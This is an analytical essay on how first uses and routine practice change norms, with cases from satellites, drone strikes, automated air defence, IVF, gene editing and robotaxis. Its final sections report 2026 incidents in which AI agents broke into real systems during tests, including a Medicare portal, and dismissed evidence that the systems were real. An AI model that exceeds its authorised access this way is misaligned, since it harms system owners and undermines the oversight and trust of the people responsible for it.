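In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which gives every state complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970 but took the principle very seriously. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) describes how the United States violated it in the 1950s to find out what weapons the Soviet Union had. Moscow protested against American balloons carrying cameras and against the U-2, a spy plane that at first flew too high for Soviet missiles to reach. Soviet radar tracked the U-2 from the start, and a missile brought one down in May 1960.

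American planners expected the same trouble with satellites. According to NASA's history of its origins, a study group warned in 1952 that a military satellite passing over Soviet territory might count as a violation of sovereignty. In February 1955 a panel advising President Eisenhower suggested that the United States launch a small scientific satellite as early as possible, to establish a principle of "freedom of space" for the military satellites that would follow. Eisenhower approved a satellite that May, officially as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation planned for 1957 and 1958.

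The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. It passed over many countries, and no government made a diplomatic protest. Four days later Donald Quarles, the US deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing that space was international. NASA records that Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

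The American public reacted loudly. The Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, feared that the Soviets would soon drop bombs from space "like kids dropping rocks onto cars from freeway overpasses". But people were alarmed about Soviet missiles and about the United States falling behind, and they wanted it to catch up. A first use can cause an uproar without anyone objecting to the point that later matters as a precedent.

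Several things made it possible for governments not to object to Sputnik. It carried a radio transmitter and no camera, and it flew during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme in which more than 60 countries took part. No clear rule covered satellites. Lawyers proposed upper limits for national airspace ranging from 12 miles to infinity, and one Soviet scholar argued that Sputnik did not fly over other countries at all, because the Earth turned beneath it.

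Washington and Moscow also both wanted free access to space. Sislin and Caddell think this was decisive, since each side expected to gain more from it than it would lose. It also helped that the Soviet Union, the country most likely to object to overflight, launched first. If an American satellite had gone first, Moscow could have called it espionage, as it had called Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual inspection flights. After Sputnik, Moscow could hardly condemn satellites for crossing borders, because its own had already done so.

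The inability to shoot down satellites is a weaker explanation for the lack of objection. Nobody could shoot one down in 1957, but the Soviet Union had protested about U-2 flights when it couldn't shoot those down either.

After Sputnik, it was still unsettled whether countries were allowed to spy from satellites. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union, from a programme called CORONA. Moscow did not protest, but this is weak evidence that it accepted satellite spying, because the programme was secret and newspapers reported only that an aircraft had caught a space capsule in mid-air. By 1962 each side had photographic satellites and knew that the other did. Even so, in 1963 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to prohibit the use of satellites for gathering intelligence.

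In private, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was relaxed. He had said in 1960 that the Americans could take as many pictures as they wanted, and in 1964 he offered to swap photographs with President Johnson. The head of intelligence at the US State Department suspected that Moscow was withholding public approval as a bargaining chip. Another American official concluded in 1964 that the world accepted satellite reconnaissance in practice, though not in law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred countries from claiming sovereignty in space.

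The best-known case of acceptance by silence took about ten years to become treaty law. Other states had not objected when a harmless object passed overhead, and the United States treated this as a precedent for orbiting cameras, a much broader reading. Companies and armies that announce firsts tend to describe them narrowly so that the claim is easier to defend, but someone who wants to rely on a precedent has a reason to describe it as broadly as possible.

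### The drone strike in Yemen

On 3 November 2002 a CIA Predator drone fired a missile at a car in Marib province, Yemen, killing six men. One was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom American officials suspected of helping to bomb the warship USS *Cole* two years earlier. Another was an American citizen. American drones had already fired missiles in Afghanistan, but this was the first known drone strike outside a recognised battlefield.

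The Yemeni government had consented to the strike and expected the Americans to keep quiet about it. Two days after the strike, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defence, publicised this first use by praising it on television, and Yemeni officials complained about the disclosure.

Unlike Sputnik, the drone strike in Yemen drew objections. Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, called it a summary execution that violated human rights, with or without Yemen's consent. Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called it "a clear case of extrajudicial killing" and warned that it might set an alarming precedent. The United States answered that it was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and that military operations in such a conflict lay outside Jahangir's mandate. Washington had previously criticised Israel for killing suspected militants, and a State Department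 spokesman said that its position on those killings had not changed. Few other governments commented publicly.

It is hard to tell what those other governments had accepted by staying silent, because Yemen, the state with the best claim to object, had agreed. They may have approved of killing terrorism suspects by drone, or they may only have seen no reason to complain on behalf of a country that was not complaining. American officials could later cite the silence as approval, and critics could answer that Yemen's consent explained it.

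The practice spread slowly at first. The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and had carried out about ten there by the end of 2007, according to counts based on press reports. It carried out more than a hundred there in 2010. The next known American strike in Yemen after the one in 2002 did not come until 2009. Strikes would probably have increased faster if the 2002 strike had removed the main obstacle. The later surge probably had more to do with the supply of drones and decisions about the war in Afghanistan. The 2002 strike's more lasting contribution may have been a legal argument, since later administrations also relied on the claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda.

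Other governments eventually did something similar. In 2015 a British drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria, and the government told Parliament and the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. By the test that Finnemore and Sikkink apply to land mines, a government that justifies itself this way still recognises a rule against what it has done. The rule still existed, though with more exceptions than in 2002.

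Bode and Huelss say that American drone practice meets neither requirement of customary law, because too few states had taken part and there was no general belief that the law allowed it. They still think it created a status quo that is difficult to challenge. In a later book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), they add that states now agree much less about the law on using force than they did ten years before. They attribute this to years of drone use and the justifications given for it, without singling out one strike.

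### Norms that change without a first

This suggests a rival explanation for the changes that publicised first uses seem to cause. Norms may shift without public debate, as people routinely use a technology in ways that never make the news. This is called practice-based change.

In their 2018 article, Bode and Huelss argue that norms emerge from developing, testing, training with and using a weapon, as well as from deliberation. Most research on international norms, including Finnemore and Sikkink's, concerns norms made by deliberation, where campaigners argued, governments negotiated, and the result was a treaty or at least a public position. Bode and Huelss also distinguish two kinds of norm. A fundamental norm, such as the protection of civilians, concerns what is morally right. A procedural norm, such as reacting quickly or obeying orders, concerns what works well inside an organisation.

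Bode and Huelss think that procedures can shape fundamental norms, whereas academics usually assume that procedures carry them out. Suppose a navy automates part of its defences because people are too slow. Crews train on the new system, engineers design the next one around it, and soon nobody remembers doing the job differently. When somebody later asks how much control a person ought to have, the navy answers by describing what its crews already do. A judgement about efficiency has become a judgement about what is proper without any debate.

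This account relies on imitation but does not require publicity. Bode and Huelss expect that once one armed force has adopted a faster system, its rivals will feel pressure to follow. They also see procedural norms that work against automation, because armed forces are built around control and many officers dislike handing decisions to software.

If a norm is whatever people routinely do, then any routine is evidence of a norm, and the theory can't be proved wrong. An armed force might automate its guns only because missiles are fast, while its officers remain uneasy about it. To show that a norm has changed, a researcher needs separate evidence of what people think is proper.

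### Sixty years of air defence

Bode's main evidence comes from air defence systems, which detect incoming aircraft and missiles and fire at them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and examines five cases in which systems hit the wrong aircraft.

Close-in systems, the last line of defence for a warship or base, spread from the late 1970s because navies feared low-flying anti-ship missiles. The Crotale entered service in 1978, the AK-630M in 1979 and the Phalanx in 1980. Crews can run them in manual mode, where a person authorises each launch, or in automatic mode, where the system fires within set limits unless a person stops it. In automatic mode, several close-in systems in the catalogue reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can weigh a decision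 to fire in that time.

Bode and Watts describe the change as a long series of upgrades. With each one, operators did less and supervised more, while the system they supervised became harder to understand. An operator with little to do for hours may then have seconds to judge whether a computer is wrong. Bode and Watts conclude that states have come to treat this reduced role as appropriate without ever saying so.

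In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old just out of training. The US Army had grown so confident in the system's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it had reduced crews' training. It also knew from exercises that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was unreliable. These mistakes were two of the system's eleven engagements in the operation.

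Since 1987, American law has forbidden missile defence systems of this type to use lethal force except by "affirmative human decision". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after 2003, thinks the law had little effect on how engineers designed the systems or how crews used them. Bode and Watts report his view that the Army could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This is better evidence of a changed norm than the upgrades are, because the Army came to expect less of the human operator while the wording of the rule stayed the same.

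In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, considered whether a ban would cover the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. It judged that both seemed to leave people with enough control, because they operate within tight limits, aim at munitions instead of people, and allow a person to override them. The campaigners' acceptance may well show that decades of use have made these systems look normal, but given their reasons, it looks more like a considered judgement than a failure to notice.

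Bode and Watts also acknowledge that they relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, which may exaggerate what a system can do. They add that they could not see the rules under which crews operate, so they often knew that a system had an automatic mode but not how often anyone used it.

### A naval officer's objections

Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy, reviewing the 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* for Air University Press, criticises its chapter on air defence. He argues that human failure was the root cause of all five accidents it covers, so they are weak evidence about automation and may even be a reason for more of it. He adds that the five cases leave out the far more numerous occasions on which such systems worked. He also disputes that these systems are fully autonomous. He says the American Aegis system fights exactly as people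 have set it to, they can switch off its automatic mode at any time, and it can report why it acted as it did.

The objection about human failure is partly right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its crew believed the airliner was a fighter descending towards them, although the system showed it climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and decided that the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker. But Aegis had helped to confuse the *Vincennes* crew by automatically changing the airliner's track number and reusing the old number for another aircraft.

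The Patriot cases fit the argument much better than two of the others, which are weak evidence about automation. The launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 was probably operating without its usual radar and command vehicles, and Bode and Watts concede that nobody knows how much of the process was automatic. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was probably using manual mode.

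Highley's complaint that Bode and her co-authors ignored successes would defeat a claim that automated air defence is unsafe, because no one can estimate an error rate from a list of errors. For the Patriot in 2003 the total number of engagements is known, and the Army itself called the proportion of mistakes unacceptable, but eleven engagements in one war are a small sample. Bode and her co-authors are making a claim about norms, though. A crew with six seconds to intervene has six seconds whether the system is right or wrong, so the crew's role is reduced in successes as well as failures. Successes may even do more to make that reduced role seem proper, since nobody investigates them, so the omitted cases could have supported the claim.

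The successes might undermine the word "meaningless". Operators may often hold fire or correct the system in cases that never reach the public. Where they can't, keeping a person in the decision may work less well, as a commentary in War on the Rocks argues about ships' self-defence. Officers who think so have a reason to accept automation and have not just drifted into it.

Highley also points out that the public has had decades to object, which would be a good argument if people had known what operators' jobs had become. A ship's gun was no secret, but before 2003 it was not widely known how Patriot crews were trained. After the accidents, the Army began requiring Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from Air Force controllers before firing. So at least one part of the drift was challenged once it became visible.

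### Loitering munitions and targeting software

*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extends the argument to two newer technologies. The first is the loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. At least 15 armed forces have them. The models designed for use against people can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away, so whoever launches one may not know where or whom it will strike. Most makers say a person approves each attack, but many of the munitions appear able to attack without approval, as Bode's policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) also notes. Bode thinks armed forces with this capability may eventually use it.

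The second is software that suggests targets or courses of action to commanders. A person still decides, but may trust the software too readily or have too little time to question it. The evidence here is more limited. Most public reporting concerns the American Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and it is hard to check Bode's view that these cases are representative.

Bode also notes that since 2019 a UN expert group, an international summit and the US government have each endorsed some form of human control or oversight of military AI. Governments are promising more human control while, on Bode's account, their armed forces settle for less. Bode says nobody intended this result, which came from many states making small decisions over decades. Bode uses the alleged Kargu-2 attack in Libya only as an illustration, so the argument would stand even if the attack never took place.

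### Telling a first from a drift

The reasons later actors give can help separate the two. American officials mentioned Sputnik as a precedent within four days of its launch. Navies that buy a Phalanx need no precedent, because they can point to the speed of missiles and the dozens of other navies with similar guns.

Knowing whose views changed first also helps. A publicised first should shift opinion among outsiders soon after the story appears, because news reaches people who have never used the technology. Drift starts with the people who do the work. Patriot crews learned to trust their software long before most citizens knew about it. A survey would have needed to include both crews and the public to detect this change and show whether the public shared it.

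Written rules can be misleading here because practice may drift while the wording stays the same. Researchers would have to compare the rule with training manuals, default settings and the time operators actually get. With the Patriot, the phrase "affirmative human decision" stayed the same for decades. A publicised first use is more likely to prompt someone to defend the act or propose new wording, as the Soviet Union did in 1963 once both sides were photographing each other from orbit.

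Some reported firsts later turn out to be false or much exaggerated, and these cases can help test whether acceptance depends on the report. If it does, acceptance should weaken among people who learn of the correction. If their acceptance doesn't weaken, either the report had an effect that outlasted the correction or it never affected them.

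## When a first use makes the rules stricter

A publicised first use can also turn people against a practice. Backlash is a reaction that makes the rule against an act stronger or more explicit, as when governments renewed their ban on poison gas after the First World War. Outrage alone does not have this effect. Airship raids in the same war outraged Londoners, but Britain later built a fleet of bombers.

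Outrage is more likely to produce a stricter rule when several conditions hold. The case must be vivid, because a death or a birth holds people's attention better than a general risk does. There must also be somebody critics can blame by name and officials can punish. An existing rule or an agreed expert view helps, because critics can then call the act a violation without first having to argue that it is wrong. Finally, a court, licensing agency or parliament must be able to act, preferably while people still care.

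The disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya met few of these conditions, and although it became famous, it did not lead to a ban. No treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, and the UN experts who described the attack could not punish anyone.

The same conditions affect what a new rule covers. If officials can punish one obvious culprit, they may let everyone else continue.

### Two first births

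Louise Brown, born in England in July 1978, was the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised outside the body and the embryo is placed in the womb. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. In both cases a small team had gone further than most of its profession thought wise, but IVF became a routine treatment and He Jiankui went to prison.

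British doctors and scientists were suspicious of IVF before 1978. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical science, rejected a 1971 funding application from Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed the technique. The council and much of the profession thought it unethical to place IVF embryos in a woman without "satisfactory evidence" that the children would face no increased risk of abnormality.

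Attitudes began to soften after a healthy baby was born, and the council called for an urgent review of its funding policy. According to *Robert Edwards*, a history of Edwards's work, the British medical and scientific establishment engaged seriously with the ethics of IVF only after the birth.

Everyone involved knew how much depended on the baby's health. *A Baby Named Louise*, a study of medical ethics in the summer of 1978, recounts that doctors ran more than 60 tests on Louise Brown in her first days. The newspaper group that bought the family's story would pay the full price only if she had no serious disability, and a television documentary showed her naked to prove that nobody was hiding one. Brown later wrote that it was hard to know what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability.

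One healthy baby, Louise Brown, was poor evidence that IVF was safe. If IVF had harmed one child in ten, the first would probably still have been healthy. But the medical profession's main objection was that IVF might produce abnormal babies, and people could see that she was healthy.

Newspapers also gave readers a family to sympathise with. For *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, Dow (2018) collected more than 140 articles from British national newspapers that year. The articles presented Lesley and John Brown as a modest, hard-working couple who had spent years trying for a child, and gave little space to the ethics of embryos. The *Daily Mail* had paid for exclusive rights to the story and needed readers to like it. Dow argues that this coverage helped IVF quickly become normal. That is plausible, but Dow did not study how readers responded.

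The Conversation reports that the family of the first IVF baby received vicious hate mail and that opponents predicted a future of genetically engineered babies. But the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, complains that some people have rewritten the history of IVF, and recalls the birth as a source of wonder and hope.

A poll from the time mostly supports the group's view. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that Gallup interviewed 2,684 Americans by telephone from 4 to 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. Of these, 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one.

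The wording of Gallup's question may have raised support for IVF a little. Gallup asked people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let childless couples have a child, and the second reason is more sympathetic. The poll also can't show that the birth changed anyone's mind, because there are no answers to the same question from before the birth.

### The delayed reaction to IVF

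The backlash came six years later and targeted research on embryos. IVF had made it possible to keep human embryos alive in a laboratory, so scientists could study them as well as place them in a womb. According to Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, the first official response came from an American advisory board, which in 1979 cautiously supported such research on condition that nobody kept an embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

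Britain set up an inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its 1984 report also recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research. Many politicians thought this far too permissive, and most of those who spoke in the debates that followed opposed such research altogether. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant.

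By then IVF itself had become hard to attack, and even Powell's bill, which did not become law, protected it. Theodosiou and Johnson describe how scientists organised a campaign that stressed a future benefit, testing embryos for inherited disease before pregnancy. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. In 1990, five days before the Commons vote, a London hospital announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. Parliament legalised embryo research that year, under licence and with the 14-day limit.

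A well-timed first use therefore helped to loosen a rule that an earlier first use had nearly made much stricter. The 1990 law also shows why a response can be hard to classify as acceptance or backlash. It allowed scientists to do the research, but required a licence and set an explicit limit.

### The gene-edited twins

He Jiankui had disabled a gene called CCR5, which HIV normally uses to enter cells. The fathers in his trial had HIV and the mothers did not. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing the work within a day of the announcement. They said the editing tool, CRISPR, might be inaccurate and change other genes by mistake.

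An international summit on gene editing was about to open in Hong Kong. Its organisers called the risks too great to permit clinical trials but, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records, they also thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible" path towards such trials. Other leading scientists called for a moratorium on editing that children would inherit. So some experts who condemned He thought the technique had been used too early, but did not want to rule it out for ever.

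On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine without a licence. *Human genome editing*, a paper on preventing similar cases, says that two colleagues received lesser sentences and that all three pleaded guilty. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such editing since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a more general law.

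China then wrote more specific rules. In 2019 it circulated two draft regulations on biotechnology, which *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes as a response to the case. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* lists the laws that followed. An article of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since 1 March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo.

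The American public seems to have reacted less strongly than scientists did. In a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2018, 60% of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease later in life. In an AP-NORC poll that December, a few weeks after He's announcement, about two-thirds favoured editing embryos to reduce the risk of diseases such as cancer. The two questions differ too much for a comparison to reveal a small change, but the results show no sign of a collapse in support. Many of these opinions were probably shallow. The Conversation cites surveys from before the twins' birth in which nearly 69% of Americans had heard or read little or nothing about gene editing.

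### Why the reactions differed

Risk explains more of the contrast than harm, which explains little because neither birth had produced a visibly injured child. The main medical objection to IVF was that the baby might be abnormal, and doctors could check for that by examining her. Examining the gene-edited twins in their first week could not show whether an unintended genetic change would cause illness decades later or pass to their own children.

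The benefits were also easier to see in 1978. A couple who had tried for years had a daughter, and a majority of Americans could imagine wanting the same help. The twins' parents could already have had children without HIV, since doctors can separate a father's sperm from the fluid that carries the virus. The editing was supposed to protect the girls from infection later in life, a benefit that would not be visible even if it worked. The parents also stayed anonymous, so newspapers could not write about them as they had about the Browns.

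Secrecy only partly separates the cases. Edwards and Steptoe had published their research for years and had asked a public body to fund it, while He concealed his work from the authorities. But many members of the international research community knew of his intentions, according to *Making sense of it all*, an analysis of how his case came about. He had hidden the project mainly from people who could have stopped it, which suggests that the secrecy was partly a result of the existing rule. Secrecy still broadened the backlash, because it gave scientists who wanted gene editing to succeed a reason to condemn him too.

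The existing rule and the weak medical case therefore probably mattered most. In 1978 Britain had no law on IVF and no agency to license it, so critics couldn't point to a broken rule or complain to a regulator. Comparing two births can't prove this, because they took place forty years apart in different political systems and differed in several other ways.

*Making sense of it all* doubts that the new rules changed much, arguing that the conditions and culture that encouraged He's ambition remained. If so, the reverse happened with American Patriot missile batteries, where practice changed while the written rule stayed the same.

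### Driverless cars after Tempe and San Francisco

Among uses of AI, driverless cars have an unusually long record of publicised accidents, official responses and opinion surveys.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first reported case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. They mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

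Arizona's governor, who had kept rules light to attract the industry, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death, but not other companies' tests. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) dates the service to 2020 and calls it the first of its kind.

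The next major case began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and drove away. The taxi, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

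This case met every condition for backlash. The human driver had left the scene, so the party officials could hold responsible was a well-known company. Cruise held conditional permits, which the issuing agency could withdraw without a new law. Acting through permits also kept the backlash narrow. Waymo kept its permits, and state regulators did not reverse their decision two months earlier to let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

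The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Major accident since the previous survey listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Tempe, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | San Francisco, October 2023 |
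| Early 2025 | 61% | |

The share of drivers who were afraid rose by ten percentage points around the time of the Tempe death. The death is a likely cause, but probably not the only one, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a widely reported crash in California five days later. Even after the rise, the share was lower than at the beginning of 2017, and it had barely fallen by the following year. The trend after that is harder to judge because later surveys count unsure respondents separately, and some of them might once have said they were afraid.

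Fear did not increase after the San Francisco accident. It had risen by 13 points in the year before, so someone who compared only 2022 with 2024 could wrongly blame Cruise for the increase. Perhaps most people who could be frightened already were, or perhaps they blamed the company and not the technology. California's regulators did not need a shift in national opinion to act.

Robotaxis continued to spread. By 2025, Wang and colleagues report, Waymo also operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, while the Chinese company Baidu ran fully driverless cars in more than ten cities and had provided over 10 million rides. Public acceptance remained fragile, and people slashed the tyres of Waymo's cars and set some on fire. These attacks show that some people still object, but the objectors can be a small minority in a city where many others use the service.

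### When AI models entered other people's systems

In 2026 AI companies disclosed an unwelcome kind of first. In July OpenAI said that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

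In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident. All four happened during tests in which Claude was told that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The newly found incident dated from January, before the other three, so the earliest known case changed within weeks, after most people had already heard about the later ones.

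Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to its surroundings as a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. It concluded that Claude had pursued its tasks recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

The change matters for any rule that follows. Stricter standards for test environments would be enough if the fault lay only in the set-up, but if it also lay in the models, regulators have a reason to demand checks on the models themselves. Anthropic stresses that each case involved a single copy of Claude pursuing its assigned task, with no attempt to conceal evidence. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but it has published one of the transcripts and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that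 evaluates AI systems.

The incident with the strongest political effect took place in Australia. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

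The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Some of the anger was about the delay. OpenAI was responsible for nearly three months of it and the government for nine days. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament in October.

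Official responses followed quickly, but by early December most were still plans.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU powers to investigate AI developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales | Enacted before the incidents; in use since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Sent in October; the Commission is assessing the replies |
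| Formal EU investigations of both companies | Reportedly planned for December or January; not opened |
| Eighteen recommendations from an Australian government review | Accepted; the government says it has begun to carry them out |
| Australian AI safety regulator, penalties and compulsory reporting of incidents | Announced on 10 November; legislation planned for 2027 |
| Australian offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Recommended as an option; not law |

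The account of the European plans comes from a Bloomberg report that cites unnamed sources. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only the requests for information. It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in October that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

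Australia, by contrast, has a vivid case and a company to name, but no regulator dedicated to AI safety. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The proposed offence would address that gap by making a company criminally responsible if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A prosecution would not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

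Australia's government was already preparing national AI standards before the breach, and Information Age says the incident gave it "more fuel" for legislation. The breach also influenced the details of the government's plans. As early as September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that new laws might require companies to report security breaches, and OpenAI's late notification is an obvious reason for such a requirement.

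The companies could change their own practices faster than parliaments could change the law. In its response of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now monitors its models more thoroughly and sets stricter requirements for outside partners that test them. A company can relax such measures without a parliament's approval, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting change than a law would be.

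### Whether backlash lasts

Public objections to IVF faded as the treatment spread. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, a review of twenty years of Australian polls, found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In the United States, 28% of people opposed IVF in 1978. The share who called it morally wrong was 12% in a 2013 Pew Research Center poll and 10% in 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. The 1978 figure is not directly comparable with the later two, because a person can oppose a procedure without calling it immoral, but the Australian polls show a similar trend.

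Americans remained divided on the related question of destroying embryos even after IVF became familiar. In the 2024 poll, 49% thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, and 43% disagreed. Millions of families had benefited from the treatment, but this did not resolve the objection that an embryo has a right to life.

The 14-day limit on embryo research has also lasted, and many countries have adopted a version of it. For decades it barely restricted research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. After they reached the equivalent of 13 days, Appleby and Bredenoord argued for extending the limit to 28. A rule's survival is therefore better evidence of support when somebody has a strong reason to break it.

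Each healthy child born through IVF weakened the old objection to it. Embryo editing cannot build a similar record of legal births, because the rules against gene-edited babies help to prevent them. The backlash is therefore partly self-sustaining, although a safer technique or a more persuasive medical need could still lead governments to reconsider.

Driverless cars fall between these cases. The Tempe death and the San Francisco accident badly damaged two companies, but neither stopped the industry from growing. Other companies kept running their cars, which gave the public more experience to judge the technology by. Fewer drivers were afraid of driverless cars after 2023, but most still were in 2025.

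The response to the 2026 break-ins will probably follow a similar pattern. People have little reason to accept AI models breaking into hospital databases or company servers, however often it happens, because the owners gain nothing from it. Agents that book travel or write software are useful, so the incidents may do little to slow their spread. The most lasting result would then be rules on how companies test their models and how soon they must report a failure, with most agents still allowed.

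Even those rules depend on what happens before governments enact them. British supporters of a ban on embryo research easily won a vote in 1985, but five years later Parliament made the research legal. Australia's government has given itself until 2027 to legislate. In that time, AI companies can argue for weaker rules, and any further incident could strengthen the case against them.

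## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

Public acceptance partly determines how long a rule against some use of AI survives. Surveys measure that acceptance more directly than parliamentary votes or newspaper coverage do. Researchers have surveyed people about autonomous weapons since at least 2013, so the evidence on weapons is older than most evidence on AI agents.

### How acceptable people find military AI

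Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers between late January and early March 2026. Three uses did not involve killing: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

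Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). This wording suits the study of norms because respondents judge what is proper for an army to do rather than what they would like. People in every country rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. The table gives average ratings for three of the uses, and average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

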